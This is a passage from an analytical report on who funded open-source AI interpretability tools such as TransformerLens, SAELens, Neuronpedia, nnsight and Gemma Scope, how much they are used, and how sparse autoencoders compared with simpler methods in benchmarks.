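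Reputation clearly matters too. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* promoted Gemma Scope alongside ShieldGemma, a set of models that filter harmful content, and promised "unprecedented transparency" into how Gemma 2 makes decisions. That promise was too strong, given that Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs an immature technique in their paper. The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 mentions a Google model that helped find a possible cancer treatment, but acknowledges that Google did not train the new tools on that model. The example seems to be there only because it sounds impressive.

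There is some evidence for recruitment as a motive for releasing weights. Callum McDougall used TransformerLens to build the ARENA training programme and later led the work on Gemma Scope 2 at Google. His career shows that companies hire people who learned or taught the subject with free tools. It doesn't show that Google released its weights to find such people, and a company that released nothing could also have hired him.

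The safety motive is harder to test, because a company that cared only about publicity would also claim to have it. But Google published some things that would be odd choices if it wanted only publicity. The team asked outsiders to check whether SAEs do worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, and whether claims about what features mean are correct. In the paper that introduced its largest set of SAEs, the team also wrote that it had become less excited about research into new SAE designs. These researchers seem to want to know the answers, even if Google's management approved the project for other reasons.

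The release may also have taken little extra work. A team that has already trained SAEs for its own research only has to clean up the files, write documentation and get permission. It's uncertain how much of Gemma Scope Google would have trained just for its own research. Its researchers would have needed many SAEs, but they might not have covered every layer of two models if nobody else was going to use them.

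### What Goodfire keeps

Google's main business doesn't depend on selling interpretability, so free tools make its models more attractive without competing with anything important it sells. By contrast, interpretability is Goodfire's business. In *Announcing our $50M Series A*, Goodfire promised more "research previews", which show people what its methods can do but don't necessarily let them run the methods.

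Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* shows what such a company can share while keeping the tool to itself. To train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire's engineers needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second, a speed Goodfire gives for a naive method, would have taken nearly a year.

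They turned to SGLang, an open-source program that companies use to run large models quickly. SGLang is fast because it cuts long documents into pieces, processes pieces of many documents together and splits the arithmetic across several processors, so an ordinary hook would return fragments of activations in a confusing order.

Goodfire's engineers changed SGLang to record each activation after the processors have combined their partial results. The program copies the activation to a spare area of the processor's memory so the model can keep running. A separate process moves it to the computer's main memory, and another process sorts the tokens back into their original documents and saves them to disk.

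One machine with eight processors could handle 14,000 tokens per second this way. Ten such machines finished the job in about six hours, or roughly 480 processor-hours, and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data. At an assumed $2 to $4 per processor-hour, the job would cost about $1,000 to $2,000, not including training the SAE.

The engineering for this job was probably worth far more than the computing. Goodfire explains its design well enough for a skilled team to copy, but its post doesn't mention releasing the modified program, the activations or the finished SAE. A university group repeating the work would have to write its own software, which might take months, before spending a couple of thousand dollars to run it.

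Decode, which doesn't sell interpretability, had less reason to keep its software private, so outsiders can try interp-engine instead.

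## How much money went in, and how much are the tools used?

Traceable payments for the tools total between $6.4 million and $14.5 million, depending on which grants count. The US government, through NSF, paid most of it under either total. Donors paid between $180,000 and $5.5 million. That range is wide because Open Philanthropy mostly funded research by people who also write software, and nobody has published how those people divided their time between the two.

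### Adding up the grants

The low figures below include only money for a particular tool, or for Decode, which runs Neuronpedia and SAELens. The high figures add grants to people and groups who write tools alongside their research. For NSF, the low figure is what the agency had legally committed by August 2025, and the high figure is the full award it announced.

| Payer and recipient | Low | High |
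|---|---|---|
| Nanda, on Manifund, to Meyer for TransformerLens | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Several donors to Lin and Decode | $167,300 | $167,300 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund regrantors to Bloom and Meyer | – | $125,000 |
| Open Philanthropy to Nanda | – | $70,000 |
| Open Philanthropy to Bau's laboratory | – | $1,773,217 |
| Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI | – | $2,642,273 |
| Open Philanthropy to Geiger's group | – | $737,000 |
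| **All donors** | **$180,300** | **$5,527,790** |
| **NSF to Northeastern University** | **$6,191,643** | **$9,000,000** |
| **Total** | **$6,371,943** | **$14,527,790** |

The largest donation went to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. Open Philanthropy recommended the four-year grant so that Nora Belrose could do interpretability research and hire others to help her. EleutherAI also makes Delphi, a program that has a language model label features and then scores the labels. Neuronpedia uses Delphi for its own labels. Belrose co-wrote a 2024 paper on labelling millions of features automatically, so some of the grant may well have paid for Delphi. She also uses shared tools, and her 2023 research on reading a model's predictions layer by layer is on TransformerLens' list of work done with the library.

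The case for counting Atticus Geiger's grant is weaker. In September 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded his group $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentoring programme, according to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024). Its stated purposes don't include a code library, although free teaching materials are a kind of shared infrastructure.

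Open Philanthropy supplied about 94% of the high figure for donor funding and none of the low figure. Donors paid about $715,000 in total if a tenth of the research grants in the high figure went into building tools, and about $1.5 million if a quarter did.

Some choices in the table are debatable. Meyer's 2023 stipend of $50,000 was for open-source tools in general, and moving it to the low column would raise the donors' low figure to $230,300. The $133,000 listed as the largest payment to Decode is a recommended amount that may not have been paid in full. NSF's award also pays for a training programme.

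Several sums are missing because nobody has disclosed them:

- the grants to Neuronpedia from the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF and Open Philanthropy, and whatever Anthropic contributed
- the rest of the money for Meyer's full-time work on TransformerLens in 2025
- the payment for the Gemma Scope dashboards
- Open Philanthropy's first grant to Bau, in April 2022
- NDIF's share of the NSF-funded computers in Illinois

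Donors therefore almost certainly spent more than $180,300 on the tools themselves. The table also leaves out unpaid work, which kept TransformerLens and probably SAELens going for long periods.

Company spending should be counted separately from donations because the only figures for it are estimates. At the prices an outside customer would pay, the computing for the first Gemma Scope would have cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million, and the computing for Gemma Scope 2 probably several times as much. Google may well have spent more on these two releases than the low figure for donations.

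### How many people use the tools?

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote on Manifund that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens. He was commenting on Meyer's July 2025 appeal, so the figure is more than a year old. He named Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research among the organisations whose code used it.

A repository is a folder of code that someone has published, usually on GitHub. Ali's count leaves out private code, including most of what companies write, and it can include a lot of code that nobody runs any more. If 30 students each publish their answers to a course that uses TransformerLens, the count goes up by 30 and doesn't fall when they stop using it.

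For Neuronpedia, the closest equivalent is interest in its source code, which had 794 stars (similar to bookmarks) and 98 forks (copies that other people can modify) on GitHub in April 2026. These numbers are a poor measure of the website's audience, because most people who look up a feature have no reason to visit GitHub, and somebody can star a project without ever using it. A count of registered users would also miss people who browse without an account.

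NDIF gives larger numbers on its home page, "100+" universities and labs and "1000+" research citations. It doesn't explain whether a university counts once one person signs up or only after regular use. The citations could be only to papers about NDIF and nnsight or could include other work by the team.

Citation counts can overstate or understate how much a tool is used. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed TransformerLens as a competitor to nnsight, so their paper is not evidence that they chose TransformerLens for their research. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compare their own feature labels with Neuronpedia's but link to the site only in a footnote and not in their reference list, so an ordinary citation count would miss this use.

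The list of research on the TransformerLens project page is far from complete. A 2025 copy lists eight papers and articles, five of them by Nanda, and apparently none from later than 2023. The list does show that Nanda used his own tool and that other people did too.

The same page displays total downloads, which are often a worse measure of use. Many projects reinstall every library and run automatic tests whenever their code changes. One project that tests 20 changes a day on three versions of Python could download a library 60 times a day, or almost 22,000 times a year, without the library gaining a user. Downloads can also undercount users, as when a university installs one copy on a cluster that 50 people share.

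SAELens and Gemma Scope are easier to find in other people's work. Google's instructions for Gemma Scope 2 use SAELens, and so does Neuronpedia's software. The experiments in Jørgensen and Hansen's paper, and in the Stanford benchmark it responds to, use Gemma Scope. This is strong evidence that people use the tools, but two papers are too few to show how common that is.

The tools can't sensibly be ranked by cost per user because their use is measured in such different ways. Nanda's $13,000 divided by Ali's 500 repositories is $26 per repository, while NSF's $6.2 million divided by 100 institutions is about $62,000 per institution. The spending also differs, since NSF's money pays several salaries over four years and the $13,000 covered two months of work on an existing library.

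### What is free software worth?

Free software has no price, so economists can't value it by multiplying price by sales, as Heise's *Harvard study* explains. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried two other methods in a January 2024 Harvard Business School working paper. They looked at open-source software that companies build into their products or use on their websites.

Their first figure is replacement cost. The Decoder's *Study* describes it as the cost of rewriting every widely used package once, which came to $4.15 billion. The other is the cost if every company that uses a package had to write its own version, and this came to $8.8 trillion. In simplified form,

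replacement cost = c₁ + c₂ + …

cost to users = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …

where c is the cost of writing a package and n is the number of companies that use it. The second total is about 2,120 times the first, which is therefore roughly the number of companies using an average package, if expensive packages count for more in the average.

The second figure is much less certain. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software (2024)* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. It also assumes that companies would neither share a replacement nor buy one. In *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, Whitacre (2024) thought the working paper seemed "fundamentally flawed", though he found parts of it helpful. He worked for the software company Sentry at the time. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the working paper's research.

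TransformerLens shows how much the two methods can differ. An experienced engineer might need one to three years to rewrite it. This range is a guess, but Meyer and Larson took about nine months to get version 3 from proof of concept to release, and they had earlier versions to build on. One year at the rate Meyer asked for in 2025 would cost $60,000, and three years at the industry salary implied by his 2023 stipend would cost about $430,000. A middle estimate is two years at $100,000 a year, or $200,000.

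Even $60,000 is more than four times the only donation for TransformerLens whose size is known. Research grants, undisclosed payments and unpaid work must have covered most of the rest.

Without the tool, most of the 500 projects in Ali's count would switch to nnsight, use PyTorch's own hooks or stop. If every project spent one week switching, at about $2,000 for a week's work, the total would be $1 million. If each project wrote its own replacement, which won't happen, the total would be $100 million at the middle estimate.

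Tools may also be getting cheaper to replace, since AI coding tools helped Decode replace nnsight with interp-engine within about seven months. Decode didn't need all of nnsight's functions, but the example suggests that a small team can now rebuild a tool for less than past spending on it would imply.

None of these figures includes the value of the research. A library that saves each of 500 people a week is worth less if they spend that week on a method that doesn't work, and many researchers now worry that SAEs are such a method.

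### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs against much simpler methods on detection and steering. Detection means recognising whether a passage contains a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering means getting a model to work the concept into its answer.

The Stanford-led team took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, using 500 for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It prepared 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test included harder passages that used a related word in a different sense.

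For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three scores was zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question gets nothing. Because steering too hard damages the model's writing, the team tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

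The simplest method that looks inside the model is the difference of means. It averages the activations for passages with the concept, averages those for passages without it, and subtracts:

w = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

The researcher detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
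|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | Not tested |

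A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. Prompting, which needs no interpretability tools, was by far the best way to steer. On the 9B model it scored about 1.07, while SAEs scored less than 0.2.

Using the training examples to choose SAE features almost closed the gap in detection, so bad labels explain much of that result. Even then, SAEs did only about as well as counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Better selection didn't help steering.

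SAEs compare even less well when cost is included. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example that a language model wrote. At that price, 144 examples for each of 500 concepts would cost under $5, a tiny fraction of the cost of training Gemma Scope. But the cheaper methods can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of, and SAEs are supposed to find others.

AxBench, which Geiger co-wrote, is one of the strongest criticisms of a method that much of the field had adopted. Open Philanthropy, the main donor behind interpretability research, partly funded it.

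### Google's negative results

Google DeepMind's own team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

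An ordinary linear probe, which learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 features fit the training data and worked on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

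The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's approximation of the activations. These too did significantly worse on the new examples than probes trained on the activations themselves, which suggests that the approximation had lost information the detector needed.

SAEs did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. For example, the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have relied on that. But finding such mistakes may not require an SAE, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) got similar results with simpler methods. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

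Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research and suspected that the field was "over-invested" in it. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour in models. Google still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, and trained its chat SAEs as the team had recommended, starting from SAEs for the base model.

Sam Marks, whose postdoctoral position Open Philanthropy had funded, disagreed with part of the team's reasoning. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task, because the probe learns from labels for that exact task. He also saw no strong reason to have expected a short list of understandable features to work better on new data. In his view, the result counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

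Marks thinks the methods matter most when nobody has the right labels. Suppose a program guesses people's professions from their biographies and partly relies on gender. A researcher could find the SAE features that respond to gender and switch them off, even if gender predicted profession in every available example. Marks admits that deleting gendered words also worked well in his test, which makes the test less impressive.

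Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason for the team's decision. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. Marks's objection to that one experiment is a good one, but it doesn't explain why SAEs also did badly at steering in AxBench.

More recent evidence supports some of the doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tests four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore approximate its input fairly well with features that are mostly wrong.

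### The reply of 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, got much better steering from other Gemma Scope SAEs by using posts from Stack Exchange to choose and label the features, instead of relying on Neuronpedia's labels. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that it matched best. Their score was

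2TP / (2TP + kFP + FN)

where TP is the number of posts with both the tag and the feature, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The weight k adjusts for how common a tag is, so that rare and common topics are comparable. For a tag on 1% of posts, k is about 10, which means a false alarm costs ten times as much as a missed post. They dropped tags with too few posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

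On several of the 11 Stack Exchange sites tested, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia's labels did about as badly as before. The random features came from SAEs that use more features at a time, but this made little difference in a separate test, so the new selection method probably explains most of the improvement.

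But the comparison with LoRA is too generous. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of testing LoRA on their new topics, which were simpler than many of Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting scored better on the new topics, and LoRA might have too. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag, while AxBench tested steering on whatever concepts were drawn from Neuronpedia's list.

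They also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. But AxBench reports choosing a strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Their method also needs labelled posts, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs. They don't recommend SAE steering for everyday products, calling it a form of "controlled damage" to the model. Their results do show that some Gemma Scope features have real effects that match a simple topic, and that the automatic labels had hidden how good the best features were.

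The dispute is also a decent argument for the shared tools, because neither team had to train its own SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen could run the critics' benchmark on one of the same models, Gemma 2 9B, using different SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. For most of the Stack Exchange sites, the whole experiment takes no more than 24 hours on one machine with H100 processors. Heavy use of Gemma Scope therefore comes partly from researchers checking whether it works.

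### Did free tools narrow the research?

AxBench, one of the field's main benchmarks, offers unusually direct evidence that free tools influence which models people study. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had SAEs, to save the cost of training their own. They included the 9B version of Gemma 2 but not the 27B version, because the list of concepts for the larger model wasn't public.

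TransformerLens also encouraged the use of small models. On its project page, Nanda tells newcomers that "you don't need large models or tons of compute" to work on important problems. That was good advice for students without money, though many of them would have had to use small models anyway. Free tools probably made small models more popular, but hardware is the bigger reason, and nnsight and NDIF make large ones easier to study.

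The tools are harder to blame for the concentration on SAEs. Researchers were already excited about SAEs in 2023, before Gemma Scope existed, and Google trained it partly in response. Once the weights, loading code and dashboards were free, a student could start an SAE project in an afternoon, which must have attracted some people who would otherwise have tried something else. But Google's team lost much of its enthusiasm for SAEs even though the free tools were still improving.

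General tools should also outlast any one method. Version 2.0 of TransformerLens removed its SAE code and left that work to SAELens. A researcher who stops using SAEs can still use TransformerLens or nnsight to collect activations for a linear probe or a difference of means. Neuronpedia has moved from neurons to SAEs and then to circuit graphs, although each change took new engineering.

SAELens and Gemma Scope depend much more on SAEs remaining useful. Even so, Gemma Scope's first weights were nearly two years old when Jørgensen and Hansen found a better way to choose features from them.

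## Would the tools exist without philanthropy?

Most of the tools would probably exist in some form without philanthropy. Google paid for Gemma Scope, and the US government paid for most of nnsight and NDIF. Nanda wrote TransformerLens because he needed it for his own research, and Lin had a working version of Neuronpedia before he received any money for it. Donors mattered most later, when they kept Neuronpedia running and may have paid for the upkeep of TransformerLens.

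### Four questions about five tools

Philanthropy could have affected whether anyone built a tool of this kind, how early it appeared, how open it was to outsiders, and whether anyone kept it working.

The alternative to a grant is rarely nothing at all, because another funder might have paid later. Suppose a grant covers T months of work, q is the chance that someone else would have paid for the same work, and d is how many months later that money would have come. If work stops in the meantime, the grant adds an average of

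(1 − q)T + qd

months of work. For a 12-month grant with a 75% chance of another funder after four months, this comes to 3 + 3 = 6 months. So a donor who could probably be replaced may still buy a lot of time. The gain is smaller if the person keeps working unpaid, as Lin did in early 2024.

The table grades the public evidence that donors changed the answer to each question. "Strong" means direct evidence points to donors and little points the other way. "Partial" means there is direct evidence but also a plausible alternative explanation. "Weak" means the case rests mostly on timing or guesswork. "Absent" means there is no evidence or someone else clearly paid.

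| Tool | Built at all? | As early? | As openly? | Kept working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Weak: Nanda needed it himself | Weak: a donor supported his research | Weak: he might have built it inside a company | Partial: donors paid Meyer, but much of the work had no known funder |
| SAELens | Partial: donors paid Bloom while he wrote it | Partial: same reason | Weak: an employer might have kept his code | Weak: the one known payment was $6,800 |
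| Neuronpedia | Absent: Lin built it first | Weak: early grants helped him continue | Partial: he also considered investors | Strong: he had run out of funding and had no income from the site |
| nnsight and NDIF | Weak: Open Philanthropy funded the laboratory first | Weak: same reason | Absent: NSF funded a public service | Absent: NSF pays the staff |
| Gemma Scope | Absent: Google paid | Absent: same reason | Absent: Google chose the licence | Partial: Decode makes the dashboards and loading code |

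The "strong" grade for Neuronpedia applies to its donors as a group. If any one of them had refused, another might have given more.

### What donors paid for that companies had not

When Nanda left Anthropic, researchers already had good free software for running and training models. In his note on the TransformerLens project page, he names Hugging Face's tools and DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. He found very little software for examining a model's internals. Companies had an obvious reason to support tools for running and training models, since their customers and engineers used them. Far fewer people needed tools for examining internals, and Anthropic kept its own private.

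Donors also seem to have helped bring a maintainer into the field. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues date Bryce Meyer's $50,000 stipend for open-source tools to August 2023, about when Meyer says he was entering the field. If he started soon after the award, his six months of funding ended shortly before Bloom asked him to take over TransformerLens.

This is better evidence than most grant dates provide. Meyer was an experienced software engineer who could easily have found other work, and the fund paid him to build this kind of tool. But he hasn't said whether he would have built it anyway. The fund was also unusually selective at the time. Its standard for grants peaked around September 2023, when it was short of money, so its managers must have thought his project was better than many they turned down.

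The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* argues that the fund fills a gap because most major donors have minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fund says government and company programmes that might help instead often have large minimums too, and many don't last long. Maintaining a code library can cost much less than those minimums. Meyer's full goal in 2025 was $30,000, which would have covered the rest of the year.

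This is a fundraising argument, and the claim about minimum grants is too strong. Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 and gave $116,072 for Sam Marks's position at Northeastern. Manifund's regrantors make much smaller grants, averaging about $15,400 across the 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, reported in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

The Long-Term Future Fund objects that Manifund doesn't guarantee that anyone with money will look at a particular application. That seems fair, since Nanda invited Meyer to apply, and a maintainer whom no regrantor knew might have waited a long time for a reply. But the fund itself kept some grants that met its standard on hold in summer 2023.

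TransformerLens' users don't seem to have been eager to pay for it either. Meta was among the organisations whose code relied on the library in 2025, according to Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali's comment on Manifund, but there is no public sign that Meta has helped fund it. Meta could easily have afforded the amount Meyer requested. Nobody may have asked, but this is still some evidence that a popular library doesn't automatically find a sponsor.

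### What would probably have happened anyway

The NSF's award is the biggest reason to doubt that the field depended on donors. Its first instalment alone, $1.6 million, was about nine times the $180,300 that donors are known to have given for particular tools. Researchers can use nnsight for much of what they do with TransformerLens, and activation patching takes about the same time in both. If TransformerLens had never existed, many of the people who used it would probably have been using nnsight by 2024.

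Without TransformerLens, some researchers could have used other free libraries. David Bau had written baukit by 2022, and in 2024 Stanford researchers released pyvene, which also lets people read and change a model's activations. TransformerLens came with more teaching material for beginners than either library, which may be part of why it became so popular. Still, researchers in 2022 could have managed with baukit, PyTorch's hooks and a lot of extra code.

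However, software libraries built at universities sometimes have donor money behind them too. Atticus Geiger helped write pyvene, and Open Philanthropy gave his group $737,000. The grant came several months after pyvene's release, so it can't have paid for the first version, but it may have helped Geiger and his colleagues continue related work. Without philanthropy, the alternatives to donor-funded tools would therefore also lose some support.

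Companies have also become more willing to release code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) introduces a library, partly because existing tools for finding, displaying and testing circuits were complicated and scattered across several libraries. Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam and his three co-authors were at Anthropic. The release suggests a company might now publish something like TransformerLens. It is weaker evidence that one would have done so in 2022, when Anthropic had built Garcon but not released it.

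A similar argument applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The Long-Term Future Fund supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, who showed that SAEs could find interpretable directions in language models. Anthropic published similar research at around the same time. A senior AI safety researcher told Zhang and colleagues that only Anthropic's paper had enough evidence to justify further work by others. Zhang found this plausible but wasn't fully convinced.

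If the researcher was right, Google would probably have trained Gemma Scope even if donors had never funded SAE research. Google had its own interpretability team and could read Anthropic's paper. Donors might have made the work happen a little sooner by paying to train people who later contributed to it, but nobody has published evidence of that.

Volunteers can replace philanthropic funding more easily for some kinds of work than for others. Without donors, they could still have added many of the same models and fixes to TransformerLens, but reviewing that code would have depended on someone having enough free time.

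Jonah Larson may have been working on TransformerLens without pay since February 2026. He named no funder when he released version 3 in April, and the library has gained support for more architectures since then. If he is unpaid, TransformerLens can survive without donors for at least a few months. But he inherited a design that Meyer had developed partly with donors' money, so the recent progress doesn't show how the library would have done without any grants.

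### Bloom's other options

SAELens is the only one of the five tools for which a funder recorded what its creator might have done without the grant. When the Long-Term Future Fund considered Joseph Bloom's first grant in early 2023, a fund manager expected that he would otherwise look for other funding and, if that failed, apply for engineering jobs at organisations such as Redwood Research, Conjecture and Ought.

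The manager encouraged Bloom to apply for those jobs because he thought people were generally more productive in an organisation than on their own. But he also thought the jobs were so competitive that Bloom probably wouldn't get one. According to Bergal and colleagues, that made it worth paying Bloom to do independent research.

This assessment is useful because the manager wrote it before anyone knew how Bloom's career would turn out. But it concerns research on decision transformers, and SAELens appeared about a year later. Without the grant, Bloom could have found another donor, joined an organisation and written a similar library there, or left the field. The grant made it more likely that he would still be doing independent research when SAEs became popular.

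Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* draws a more direct link between the release of SAELens and the $25,000 that two regrantors gave Bloom in July 2023. He had been an independent researcher for about six months, and the money let him continue for another six.

Manifund wrote this account to raise money, and it chose the example after the project had succeeded. It acknowledges that it looked at a few successes, so the account can't show how often similar grants produced nothing. Bloom also had other funders. His own account of what he would have done without each grant would be much better evidence, especially if he had applied for the engineering jobs and could say whether he got an offer.

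### Who else would have paid for Neuronpedia?

Austin Chen described his $2,500 donation in 2023 as a retroactive grant, meaning a reward for Lin's past work, so it can't have caused Lin to build the first version. It might have encouraged him to continue, but he was already very enthusiastic about the project.

By the time his $25,000 grant was running out, Lin was considering other sources of money. In a post about Neuronpedia, he wrote that he was "open to investment for equity", although he seemed unsure about the idea. An investor would have wanted the site to make money eventually, perhaps by charging researchers or selling private versions to companies. Neuronpedia might have survived that way, but it would probably have been less open. (Anton Makiievskyi had jokingly asked to buy a subscription to the game, and Lin replied "if only!")

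The situation was more urgent in February 2024, when Lin was paying the bills himself. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin listed a lack of money for servers among the ways the project could fail.

Lin's applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants both seem to have succeeded. He reported a grant from the fund, and Manifund lists the OpenAI programme among Neuronpedia's later donors. So when he thanked OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2025, it was probably for funding as well as data and code. The size of OpenAI's grant isn't public.

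The Long-Term Future Fund's grant may have been much larger than any other known donation to Neuronpedia. Zhang and colleagues list an anonymous award of $275,000 in March 2024 for an "AI interpretability research platform for LLMs". It covered a stipend, computing and contractors, which were also the main costs in Lin's budget. Lin had applied for at least $250,000 a month earlier.

The award could have gone to a different project, but the date, amount and purpose all fit Neuronpedia. If Lin received it, known donations for particular tools rise from $180,300 to $455,300. The money would also have covered about 13 months of his budget, which would help explain how he kept working after paying for the site from his savings.

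OpenAI's grant makes the Long-Term Future Fund look easier to replace. If the fund had refused to support Neuronpedia, OpenAI's grant might have kept the site running for part of 2024. But OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team that May, so Lin could not have counted on another grant from the same programme. By October 2026, Anthropic was also supporting the site. Without charitable donors, Neuronpedia might have survived on support from companies whose methods it displays, if they had been willing to give enough.

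Lin could clear up much of this by saying what he planned to do in March 2024 if the fund refused. He might have continued for a year on his savings, or he might have been about to look for a job. Knowing the size of OpenAI's grant would also help, because $20,000 would have funded him for a month and $250,000 for a year.

### Did Open Philanthropy's grants lead to nnsight?

Open Philanthropy was funding Bau's laboratory by April 2022, two years before NSF's award began. Philanthropy may have taken the first risk, with government following, but the same dates would be likely if the two funders had independently noticed a good laboratory.

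The amounts are consistent with either explanation. Open Philanthropy's grant of $562,128 over two years averaged about $281,000 a year, compared with $2.25 million a year for NSF's full award. The smaller grant may have paid for papers that helped Bau win the larger one, but his laboratory might have produced enough good work with other money.

In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund also gave Bilal Chughtai $42,460 for interpretability research with Bau as his mentor. The grant shows that the laboratory's support came from a mix of sources, although its stated purpose doesn't include nnsight.

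Records could answer much of this question. nnsight's commit history would show who wrote the earliest versions, and the university's payroll would show which grants paid them at the time. Bau's NSF proposal would show which earlier results he relied on. Open Philanthropy's claim to have helped create nnsight would be much stronger if people it was paying had produced most of those results. NSF's reviewers might have approved the project even without those results, so their comments would also be useful.

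### People who move between donors and companies

Donors and companies often pay the same people at different times. Nanda worked at Anthropic, did independent research with a grant, and then joined Google DeepMind. Zhang believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent SAE researchers the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the government has also benefited from some of this training.

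Public tools also benefit from companies' work. Nanda credits Anthropic's Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garcon and showing him the value of good research infrastructure. He based much of TransformerLens' interface on Garcon. Anthropic therefore paid for some of the experience and ideas behind TransformerLens, though not for the library itself.

It is hard to know what would have happened without philanthropy. If nobody had funded independent researchers, some would have joined companies sooner and built tools there. Their employers might have kept those tools private, as Anthropic kept Garcon, or released them, as it later released circuit-tracer. Other researchers would have failed to get jobs and left the field. The effect of donors depends on how many people would have taken each path, which nobody has counted.

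Company employees also help decide where donors' money goes. Manifund's records show a $250,000 deposit in Nanda's account, probably his regranting budget. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgement about projects but little spare money. In 2026 it wanted such employees to start funding part of their regranting budgets themselves.

An employee of Google or Anthropic is well placed to know which tools researchers need. Nanda could see the problem with TransformerLens and invite the right person to solve it, which an ordinary donor might not have managed. But the Long-Term Future Fund gives its independence from AI companies as one of the main reasons to support it, arguing that people who hope to work for a company may be less willing to criticise that company. Donors who want to balance the companies' influence therefore do so less effectively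 when they ask company employees to choose the grants.

Manifund's regrantors are known to have paid $22,300 for these tools, less than half a percent of the $5.1 million they have given to all projects. It would be hard to argue that Nanda used the programme mainly to get free software for Google, though the Gemma Scope dashboards are the best reason to worry that he did.

### Did donors save Google money?

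Most of Gemma Scope's features had no dashboards at release, and Decode asked donors on Manifund to pay for the missing ones. Nanda, who led the Google team, had suggested that Decode apply.

Without the donated money, Google might have paid, Decode might have used its other funds, or nobody might have made the remaining dashboards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances were 20%, 30% and 50%. Then, on average, 20 cents of every donated dollar saved Google money, 30 cents freed Decode's money for something else, and 50 cents paid for dashboards that otherwise wouldn't exist. The real split depends on how likely each outcome was.

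Google might well have paid for the dashboards itself, because it wanted researchers to choose Gemma and the dashboards made Gemma Scope much more useful. They probably cost little compared with what Google had already spent on training and storage. Companies can also help fund Neuronpedia, as Anthropic has.

Without philanthropy, Google probably wouldn't have paid for the full set of dashboards in 2024, or would have taken longer. It had already released the weights without waiting for the dashboards, and Decode had no other money set aside for them. Researchers who could write code could use the weights without dashboards, so Google had met its main promise. A large company may also leave a cheap job undone because nobody has the authority or time to arrange it.

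Decode's own funds are harder to rule out. It had finished about 20% of the dashboards before it applied, so it had some way to pay for those. It might have continued more slowly, or made dashboards only for the features people asked to see. The applicants planned to spend the whole grant on computing and none on salaries, but that doesn't show what Decode would have spent without the grant.

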